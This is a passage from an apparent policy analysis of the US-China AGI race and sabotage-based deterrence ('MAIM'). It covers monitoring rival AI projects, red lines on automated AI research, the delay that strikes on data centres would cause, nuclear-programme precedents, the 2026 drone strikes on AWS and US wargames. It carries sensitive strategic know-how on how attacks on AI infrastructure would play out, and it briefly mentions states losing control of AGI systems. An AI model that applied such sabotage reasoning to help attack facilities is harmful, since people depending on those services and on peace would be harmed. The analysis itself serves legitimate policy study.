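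Keeping the best systems private could also make leads last longer. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, lets a trailing company copy some of the leader's progress, but only if it can question the leader's model. The copy may have gaps, and The Decoder's report raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If the leaders withheld their best systems, Chinese companies would lose this shortcut just as Chinese officials lost sight of the frontier. A laggard could then reasonably raise its estimates of both the size of the lead and how long it would last.

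Chinese intelligence can concentrate on a few American companies, while American agencies have to guess which of many Chinese companies will produce the next surprise. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American leaders at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese developers whose ranking keeps changing. DeepSeek was little known before it shook American technology stocks in early 2025.

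### What computing power reveals

Large data centres are easier to detect than new ideas. Kreps suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use could verify what a country is doing without intrusive inspections. These methods are good for estimating how large a project a country could run. A country without enough chips or electricity for a large project probably isn't running one, and new power stations take long enough to build that a rival would have some warning.

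It is much harder to tell what a rival's chips are doing than to count them. Of two identical data centres, one might use 10 per cent of its capacity to train a new model and the other 80 per cent, an eightfold difference, with the rest serving customers. Their owners' training methods may also differ. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assumed, an analyst whose knowledge of those methods is a year out of date adds a threefold error, so the combined error can be 24-fold even if the chip count is exact. Automated AI research would be particularly hard to recognise from outside, because thousands of copies of a model could do research on the same machines as copies answering customers' questions.

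Even partial warning can persuade a government to wait. The state that faces a war cost of 2 would attack if θ were 0.4. But if monitoring had a little more than a one-in-three chance of revealing the rival's final advance in time to respond, the chance of being overtaken without warning would fall below 0.26, and the state would do better to wait. It might still attack if a warning came, but it would no longer attack earlier for fear of getting none.

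### What China would have to believe

A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to interpret all this evidence. In estimating a 70 per cent chance that it would come to fear near-total disempowerment, Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, because American companies probably can't keep a determined state out. He also thinks predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. Doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence also seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the doubters are wrong, China could have excellent information about American models and still be taken by surprise.

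China would have both a reason and an opportunity to attack only if the AI transition took months to a few years. If AI improved itself within days, China would have no time to react. If the transition took many years, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks the intermediate pace is most likely because progress has been fairly steady, though a large breakthrough in methods could still surprise everyone.

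China would also have to believe that stealing or copying American models, the course Mueller described, would not be enough. One reason it might not be, according to Delaney, is that a country with fewer chips can't run as many copies of a stolen model. The 2026 figures give Chinese leaders some reason to be confident that they can catch up with what American companies publish. The figures reveal little about the models those companies keep to themselves, and a government that discovered a large hidden lead might suddenly lose that confidence.

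### Where to draw a red line

If governments can't agree on a threshold, they could threaten to respond to a particular activity. Defenders of MAIM propose fully automated AI research, the stage they fear most, as the activity that would trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from research that people do with AI's help, and agree with critics that a threat tied to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

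Their line would be harder to identify in a real laboratory than in theory. A company might let AI run 60 per cent of its experiments this year, 90 per cent next year and 99 per cent the year after, with a few people approving the results throughout. Delaney calls even this red line fuzzy and warns of salami-slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. In the example, a government that compared θ with its threshold every month would still attack when the total danger became too great, however small the last step was. Real governments tend to wait for an event, partly because they have to explain to their citizens and allies why they acted when they did.

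Abecassis worries that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks of starting, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections proved too optimistic. An earlier line gives rivals more time to respond, but it forbids more of the ordinary work that companies and governments want to continue, so fewer states will accept it.

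They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, yet the risk makes Russia more careful.

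Both examples involve acts that the other side would notice, since everyone would know if the American power grid failed, and radar can follow an aircraft. Only the response is uncertain. With automated research, a government may also be unsure whether the act has taken place. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this uncertainty would exist without MAIM, a policy of attacking when a line is crossed depends on being able to tell that it has been crossed.

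Suppose intelligence agencies find an indicator, such as an unusual pattern of energy use, that appears in 80 per cent of projects that are automating their research and in 20 per cent of harmless ones. For simplicity, assume that every automated project would bring a power shift within a year, and that a government attacks whenever the chance of such a shift is above 26 per cent. The results for 100 projects depend on how many are automating their research.

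| Projects automating their research | Attacks without the indicator | Attacks with the indicator | Attacks on harmless projects, with the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26 | 18 |
| 30 | 100 | 38 | 14 |

If only 10 of the 100 projects are dangerous, a government without the indicator would attack none of them. With the indicator, an alarm raises the chance that a project is dangerous from 10 to about 31 per cent. That is enough for the government to attack, although most of the projects it attacks are not dangerous. If 30 projects are dangerous, a government without the indicator would attack all 100, and the indicator prevents 56 of the 70 mistaken attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20 to 2 per cent would reduce the mistaken attacks to about one or two in either case.

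## Whether an attack would stop an AI project

Even a government that never had a false alarm would have to decide whether an attack would stop a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the "relative ease" of sabotage as the reason MAIM already exists. Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage probably would not work. The two sources disagree partly because an attack might shut down a data centre within minutes and still leave its owner able to build the same system a year later.

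### What an attacker would have to destroy

An advanced AI project needs specialised chips, buildings with enough power and cooling to run them, and people who know how to train a model. Its main product is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The replacement times below are rough judgements for one project in a rich country. They would be longer if many projects needed the same equipment at once.

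| Part of the project | Whether the owner can copy or hide it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cannot be copied, but can be spread over many sites | Months if other data centres can spare some; a year or more if factories have to make them |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Hard to hide at large scale | One to several years |
| Model weights | Easy to copy and to hide | Hours from a copy; months of training without one |
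| Research knowledge | Spreads through code, documents and people | Mostly survives the loss of a data centre |
| Skilled staff | Can work from many places | Years to train new specialists |

The chips and their power supply are easy to find and slow to rebuild, which helps an attacker. But a model with a trillion weights fits on a pocket-sized disk, and the staff would still know how to train it. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that sabotage would slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. Better chips and training methods do not depend on one enormous site, and with enough of these improvements, a state could move past today's frontier without a very large data centre.

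The length of the delay depends on how much computing power survives. Scher and colleagues assumed that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Suppose an attack leaves a share *f* of a country's chips working, nobody replaces the rest, and methods keep improving at that rate. The country then reaches any given level of ability late by

log(1/*f*)/log 3 years.

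| Chips that survive | Delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months |
| 10% | 25 months |
| 1% | 50 months |

Destroying half of a project's chips would delay it by eight months. To delay it by about four years, the attacker would have to destroy 99 per cent of them, which is close to the share of an enemy's nuclear weapons that a disarming strike has to destroy. The real delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods, or shorter, because the owner would buy replacements.

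An eight-month delay can still matter a great deal in a close race. It would erase a six-month lead, whereas a half-built nuclear arsenal delayed by eight months is nearly as threatening. The attacker benefits in this way only if it has a strong AI project of its own. The victim, now in second place, would have the same motive to attack the new leader.

A delay could also reduce the danger of an accident. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that researchers could use the time to find better ways of controlling AI, and governments could use it to prepare. But the attack would not make them do so, and a victim trying to catch up might take less care than before.

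### Burying a project or moving it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it impractical for a leading project to protect its chips from missiles by putting them underground. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and expanding it to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. A rival would also have several years to interfere with construction.

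Money is a weaker obstacle to building data centers underground than it looked in 2025. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Time is a harder obstacle to overcome, because a state that spent several extra years digging to protect its project could lose the race to AGI.

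Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They argue that even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

Wildeford and Delaney give more weight to a project's ability to move. Its owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, continue training at another or divide the work among many sites. They contrast such an attack with nuclear retaliation, which is very likely to devastate its target. Nobody knows how well sabotage would work against a leading AI project.

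A project that divides a training run among distant sites may train more slowly even if nobody attacks it, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and do this faster inside one building than across a continent. Replying to Wildeford and Delaney, one defender of MAIM argued that all large-scale AI development could still be severely disrupted. If that changed, states that valued the standoff might agree to keep their chips concentrated.

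The same reply counted stealing model weights as sabotage, since it also narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may be easier than stopping a project. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, the highest of which would keep out a major state's best spies. AI companies generally reach the second or third and, according to the paper, probably could not reach the highest within a few months. A laggard with skilled staff could therefore close much of the gap without destroying anything. But theft does not reduce the danger of an accident, because a second state would then be running the same system.

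### The record against nuclear programmes

No publicly known attack has aimed to stop a rival from building advanced AI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Like AI projects, these programmes involve both large, visible facilities and knowledge that bombing does not destroy.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein's government put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb. Inspectors learned how large that programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer, partly because Iraq's intentions before the raid are unclear.

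Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor was a clearer success. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt. However, Syria had depended on North Korean help, so it could not easily start again. The leading American and Chinese AI companies have much more expertise of their own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage. This computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before it was discovered in 2010. Iran replaced the machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it expanded its own hacking forces, and American officials later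 blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on US banks.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. Officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. An early American intelligence assessment put the setback at only a few months, as Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* gives later estimates of one to two years from the Pentagon and "many years" from Israel's atomic energy commission. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could start enriching uranium again within months. The estimates differ partly because officials were measuring different things, since a country can resume enrichment long before it can build a weapon.

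The United States and Israel began bombing Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after their first campaign. One of President Trump's aims was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to Sullivan's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026). The new war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In August, experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further. By September, Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

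The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

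A state that lost a data centre to an attack would have similar reasons to scatter and hide what remained. Its rival would then know less about the project, which matters because MAIM depends on states seeing when a rival's project becomes dangerous. A first attack could therefore make a second one more likely to hit the wrong target.

An attack that only delays an AI project may have to be repeated. If each attack causes an eight-month delay and the attacker wants a delay of five years, it needs eight attacks. If each has a 10 per cent chance of starting a major war, the chance that at least one does is about 57 per cent. Israel and the United States could accept a second campaign partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Even a first attack on an American or Chinese project would carry a much greater risk.

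### Drones over the Gulf

The war with Iran also included the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud computing companies. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides its network in the Emirates into three zones so that a failure in one does not stop the others, but the attack took two of the zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

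Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. They also affected ride-sharing, food delivery and business software. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and that the military did not disclose whether the attack had affected its work. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon because it supported the American military, and did not mention stopping the development of a new AI model as an aim.

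The damage lasted longer than Fortune (2026) suggested two days after the attack, when it described the disruption as localised and limited. Later in March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain site again. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Haranas reported that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with no date for restoring service. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

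Drones put large commercial data centres out of action for more than six months, so such buildings are as vulnerable to sabotage as Hendrycks and his co-authors believe. But most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect.

An AI training project might be harder to move than a bank's software was, because a leading training run may need a large share of its owner's chips, while a bank's software needs only a small part of a data centre. An Amazon business partner told Haranas that computing capacity was already scarce in 2026. In an emergency, however, a government could move chips from ordinary commercial work to the project it cared about most. To stop the project, an attacker would then have to hit many sites that serve the public, which would make the attack harder to pass off as limited.

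### If covert sabotage stops working

AI is quickly becoming better at hacking. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which had stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. But a real AI company could have its own models looking for intruders, and the leading company might have better models than its attackers have.

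British officials see AI helping both cyber attackers and defenders. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said software makers were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). One of his senior colleagues thought attackers could use AI more freely than defenders for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders have to test a repair before installing it on a system people depend on, while attackers can risk a failed attempt. But breaking into a network is easier than stopping the project that runs on it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that very few cyberattacks have had a major impact, even in wars involving states with strong hacking forces.

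The paper argues that a well-funded project would probably become harder to sabotage over time. Its owner could use large numbers of AI systems to repair flaws in its software, and AI-assisted surveillance could help catch intruders and disloyal employees. The paper therefore warns that deterrence may come to depend on missiles alone.

Even imperfect security could lead a rival to conclude that only a missile strike would protect it. A rival with weak hackers might lose its covert options while stronger states kept theirs, and another might still get in but do too little damage to matter.

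The paper also describes how such a strike could start by mistake. A state hides its most advanced work, and its rival tries to guess where. The rival wrongly decides that a data centre is training the most powerful system yet, and fires missiles at it to keep its threat believable. The victim knows the site was harmless and sees an unprovoked attack on its territory, which could lead to nuclear war.

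This danger does not lead *Against racing to AGI* to reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. The paper leaves open which risk is greater.

### What would count as a secure second strike

Wohlstetter's test of whether a force deterred an attack was whether it could strike back afterwards. An AI project does not pass this test just by surviving an attack and continuing its research, because the research does the attacker no immediate harm. Three things could partly fill the role that missile submarines play for a nuclear power.

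Backup copies of a model's weights can preserve what a project has already achieved if it is attacked. The copies are useless without chips to run them, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A surviving copy would allow retaliation only if the model could itself be used as a weapon, for example to disable the attacker's networks. Each copy also gives spies another chance to steal the model. If each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the risk that at least one is stolen rises from 5 per cent with one copy to about 40 per cent with ten. Adding submarines to a nuclear force carries no similar risk of theft.

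Dispersing an AI project's computing across several sites helps the project keep making progress after an attack. This makes an attack less useful without threatening retaliation. It also makes the project harder for a nervous rival to watch and may slow training.

**A separate power to retaliate** is the closest match to a second-strike force. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, aircraft, missiles and hackers, which they could still use if an attack destroyed a training run. As with other threats to punish sabotage, the weakness is that the attacker may not believe the threat.

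Nuclear forces can deter an attack on a country without helping it win the AI race. Copies of its models and dispersed chips protect the AI project itself, even if the country is using it to seek dominance.

### When neither side holds back

Making AI projects survivable removes the temptation to attack them, but also the threat that is supposed to restrain the leading state. The size of this problem depends on *s*, the chance that an attack would stop a project for good.

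In an earlier example, superintelligence was worth 100 to a state, and trying to build it reduced that state's payoff by 10. A state that expected an attack would give up only if *s* was above 90 per cent. Suppose its rival expects to lose 60 on average if the project continues, and 30 from the consequences of attacking it. The rival will attack only if *s* × 60 is greater than 30, so *s* must be above 50 per cent.

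| Chance that an attack stops the project for good | What the leader does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Holds back | Has no reason to attack |
| Between 50 and 90% | Races | Attacks |
| Below 50% | Races | Accepts the danger |

Supporters of MAIM want to keep AI projects in the top row, where the leader expects to fail. AGI Rideout would move them towards the bottom row and help countries withstand whatever the winner does next. Neither row should lead to an attack. The middle row could, because the leader thinks the project is safe enough to continue while the rival thinks it is exposed enough to attack.

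A 90 per cent chance of permanently ending a rival's AI project, as in the top row, looks difficult to achieve. Israel and the United States had overwhelming advantages over Iran and attacked its nuclear facilities in two campaigns, but still could not be sure they had stopped the programme. The leading AI states have more money and expertise than Iran, and their most important assets are easier to copy than a centrifuge. A single attack might delay one of their projects by months or years. Repeated attacks could come closer to ending it permanently, but the risk of war would grow.

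The leader also has a strong reason to leave the top row. If it holds back, it gains nothing. If it protects its project well enough to reduce *s* to 30 per cent, the rival does not attack, and racing is worth 90. But an attack is still worthwhile while *s* is above 50 per cent, so a rival that saw the protection going up would do better to attack then than to wait. An agreement not to fortify could prevent this, but the leader would have to leave its most valuable project exposed for as long as the agreement lasted.

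These figures leave out what the leader would lose if the attack led to fighting. If the leader expected to lose a further 30, it would hold back whenever *s* was above 60 per cent, and the dangerous range would shrink to between 50 and 60 per cent. An attack that probably would not end the project permanently could then still deter the leader, because the leader would fear war as well as sabotage.

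## What leaders have done and what they might do

These thresholds assume that leaders compare their expected losses and act on the result. In Root's basic game, each side does best by sabotaging the other, yet there is no public evidence that the United States or China has attacked the other's AI projects. American leaders have at least twice watched a hostile state get close to building an atomic bomb, discussed attacking it first, and held back. Their reasons give some idea of which parts of the models matter in practice.

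### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and no Soviet promise of restraint would have reassured them for long. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a strong American ideal. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, was among those who wanted to strike before the Soviet arsenal grew.

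Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The closest historical test is the nuclear monopoly, which the United States let end without going to war. One reason was military weakness, since it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic test, which had taken place three weeks earlier.

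The motive for preventive war remained after the nuclear monopoly ended, because the United States was still far ahead and expected its lead to shrink. The historian Marc Trachtenberg traced the next five years of debate in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988). In April 1950 a government policy paper, NSC 68, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. The paper nevertheless rejected preventive war as morally repugnant and uncertain to succeed. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. President Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

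President Eisenhower found the question of preventive war harder than his predecessor had. In 1953 he asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. By early 1955 his administration had formally ruled this out. Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having, since the victor would be responsible for a ruined and starving region from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In the simple models, the winner gets the whole prize without that burden.

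Trachtenberg found that the shifting balance strongly affected American policy even though it did not lead to preventive war. In late 1950, when American forces were weak, officials were anxious to keep the Korean War from spreading. By 1953, after a huge military build-up, they were much more willing to threaten escalation. If an AGI race followed a similar pattern, a state that expected to fall behind would become more demanding over Taiwan or trade while it still had the advantage. War could then start over one of those disputes without anyone having decided to attack a data centre.

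### China's first bomb

President Kennedy thought that a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that he mused aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. His officials began contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that this was all talk and that there had been no serious planning. But declassified documents show that Bundy himself passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and tried to interest Soviet diplomats in joint action.

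In February 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States could get China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. Their reply in April listed blockades, sabotage, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in the covering memo, Air Force General Curtis LeMay called overt military force unrealistic. One of his reasons was the commitment problem, since nothing guaranteed that China would keep its word even if force made it sign. He also warned that an attack could bring retaliation and escalation, and would be hard to justify to the rest of the world.

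LeMay thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. The Soviet Union had already stopped helping the Chinese programme, so Kennedy had some reason to hope for cooperation. But the Soviet ambassador showed no interest when Bundy raised the subject in May, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rebuffed later American approaches. American officials kept exploring military action without him.

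The case for attack weakened most after Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, studied what a Chinese bomb would change. By late 1963 he had concluded that it would neither seriously threaten American interests nor alter the regional balance of power. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgement that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. Johnson expected China to keep supporting revolutions and fighting small border wars, and he recommended relying on deterrence. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

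The earlier sabotage calculation shows how much such a judgement can matter. In that example, a state expected to lose 100 if its rival succeeded. An attack would halve the chance of that happening, but the state would lose 15 from retaliation. Attacking was therefore the better choice if the rival's chance of success was above 30 per cent. If an analyst persuades the state's leaders that they would lose only 20 from the rival's success, an attack is not worthwhile even if the rival would otherwise be certain to succeed.

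American intelligence was also much worse than it looked. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and thought they had found a reactor making it at Baotou, but there was no plutonium reactor there. The Lanzhou plant was only months from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb, yet officials at the US arms control agency estimated that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages of equipment needed. An attack planned in 1963 might have concentrated on Baotou instead of Lanzhou.

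China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964. President Johnson, who was about to face an election, had not wanted a confrontation, and his advisers afterwards considered force viable only if China first committed major aggression against a neighbour. Five years later, during border clashes between China and the Soviet Union, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

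These decisions are only partly reassuring about AGI. The strongest reason for restraint in 1964 was that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, and a leader who expected a rival's AGI to end his country's independence would not have that reason. The debates of 1945 to 1954 are better evidence, because American leaders held back even though they expected the Soviet arsenal to be devastating. They did so because they expected heavy losses in a war, doubted that an attack would settle the matter, and had moral objections. The United States and China would expect even heavier losses today, since both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

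Kennedy also had time, which favoured restraint. For his first two years in office, nobody in his government prepared a comprehensive analysis of what a nuclear China would mean, and Robert Johnson took about another year to reach his conclusion. If the Chinese programme had been 12 months from success when Kennedy first became alarmed, he would have had to decide without Johnson's conclusion.

### Which nuclear programmes states attack

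A few famous cases can mislead, so the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a pattern in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). Kreps later co-wrote the 2025 collection on the AGI race. The paper collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that leaders considered but did not carry out is important, because a study of bombings alone would omit much of the evidence about restraint.

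Their statistical analysis tested whether states target programmes that they find especially threatening. They found that an attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely when

- the two countries had fought each other before;
- the country building the bomb was highly autocratic;
- their foreign policy interests diverged widely.

This pattern fits the models because leaders respond to what they fear a rival will do with its new power, as well as to the power itself. Britain's first nuclear test in 1952 did not lead American leaders to consider bombing British laboratories. China meets all three conditions from the American point of view, although the two countries' armies last fought each other in the Korean War. The finding therefore suggests that American officials will at least discuss attacking a Chinese AGI project, which some analysts are already discussing.

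The study is weaker evidence of whether leaders would go through with an attack. Every target in it lacked nuclear weapons. So did Iraq, Syria and Iran when other states bombed their nuclear sites, and Iraq when it was invaded in 2003. The United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons. The data also depend on what governments have released. In 1964 an American official told an interviewer about Kennedy's interest in attacking China, but the interview stayed classified for 30 years. Other governments may have come close to attacking without leaving any public record.

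### Rehearsing the decision

No leader has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised an imaginary American president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later they heard that a leading American company had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support.

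Participants spent much of the discussion on whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge frontier AI for itself, at home and abroad, and to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful. To speed up American progress, they often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

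Participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how much danger they would accept. Those who believed in it called for a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

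All of them were responding to the same scenario, which supports Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI can matter as much as its capabilities. Their responses also show how a belief about technology can weaken restraint indirectly. The more aggressive participants wanted to bypass the usual procedures, but a government also uses those procedures to find out whether its intelligence is poor or its allies object. In 1963 such procedures produced LeMay's memo and Robert Johnson's study.

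The Chinese programme in the scenario would be harder to recognise today than the exercise suggests. Amazon alone has committed more than $200 billion for 2026, so a budget of that size no longer shows by itself that a country has begun a crash programme. A real president would probably see a mix of public subsidies, company spending and rumours, without a clear 12-month deadline.

Two Moonshots is one of nine scenarios in a series. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 people per session. He describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. A session can reveal a question that nobody in government is ready to answer, or an assumption that changes the advice people give. But six runs cannot show how often real officials would choose force, and the players don't face the consequences of a mistake.

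Another limitation of the design is that the players represent only the American side, while the scenario determines what China does. Schelling's multiplier depends on each side becoming more dangerous because it sees the other becoming frightened, which can happen only in games with teams for both countries, such as those Abecassis described. Even then, Americans playing Chinese leaders may reproduce American assumptions about China.

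### Planning to intervene

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a scenario exercise in which US officials would work out what might lead Washington to block a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. The exercise is one of his recommendations in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026).

Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than predicting when it will arrive, and asks how it would affect the two countries. He doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to make it do specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. A state could gain power through economic growth, influence over information or new weapons, but it could also lose power if it lost control of its AGI systems or if they disrupted its politics.

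He divides the race into four phases, and the models suggest a different danger in each.

| Phase in the report | Main danger suggested by the models |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Each overestimates the other's progress and gives up caution |
| One state is on the cusp | The laggard has its strongest reason for a preventive attack |
| One state has AGI and the other does not | The leader attacks to keep its monopoly, or the laggard tries to sabotage or steal the system |
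| Both states have AGI | Each fears that the other could disarm it, as in the nuclear models |

Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct, visible moment. The government being watched might think it was still in the first phase while its rival thought the second had begun. Each would consider its own conduct normal for the phase it thought it was in.

The proposed exercise could reduce the danger if it showed officials in advance how little they knew. In a similar effort in 1963, the Pentagon asked for ways to coerce China, and the Joint Chiefs' study mostly gave reasons for doubt. But planning can also make an attack easier to carry out, because a frightened president has a new option once officers have chosen targets and weapons.

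Much of the public reaction concerned bombing. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article on the technology site Futurism, quoted him as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and as suggesting that cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Other coverage included his warning that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

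William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, replied that attacking data centres because of what China might later do with them would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection is about evidence as well as escalation, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast.

Some coverage soon described the recommendation to hold an exercise as a proposal to attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, did so in its title. The headline of the Chinese news site Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) made a similar claim and called the idea reckless in the extreme. The article acknowledged that a think tank does not make American policy but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere.

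Kennedy's plans stayed secret, so they could not deter or alarm China, but a public debate can do both. Chinese officials would worry more if they thought Washington had become more likely to adopt the idea, even if they didn't believe it had already done so. If they respond by moving AI projects to hidden sites, American officials may take this as evidence that China has something to hide.

### What Beijing is trying to build

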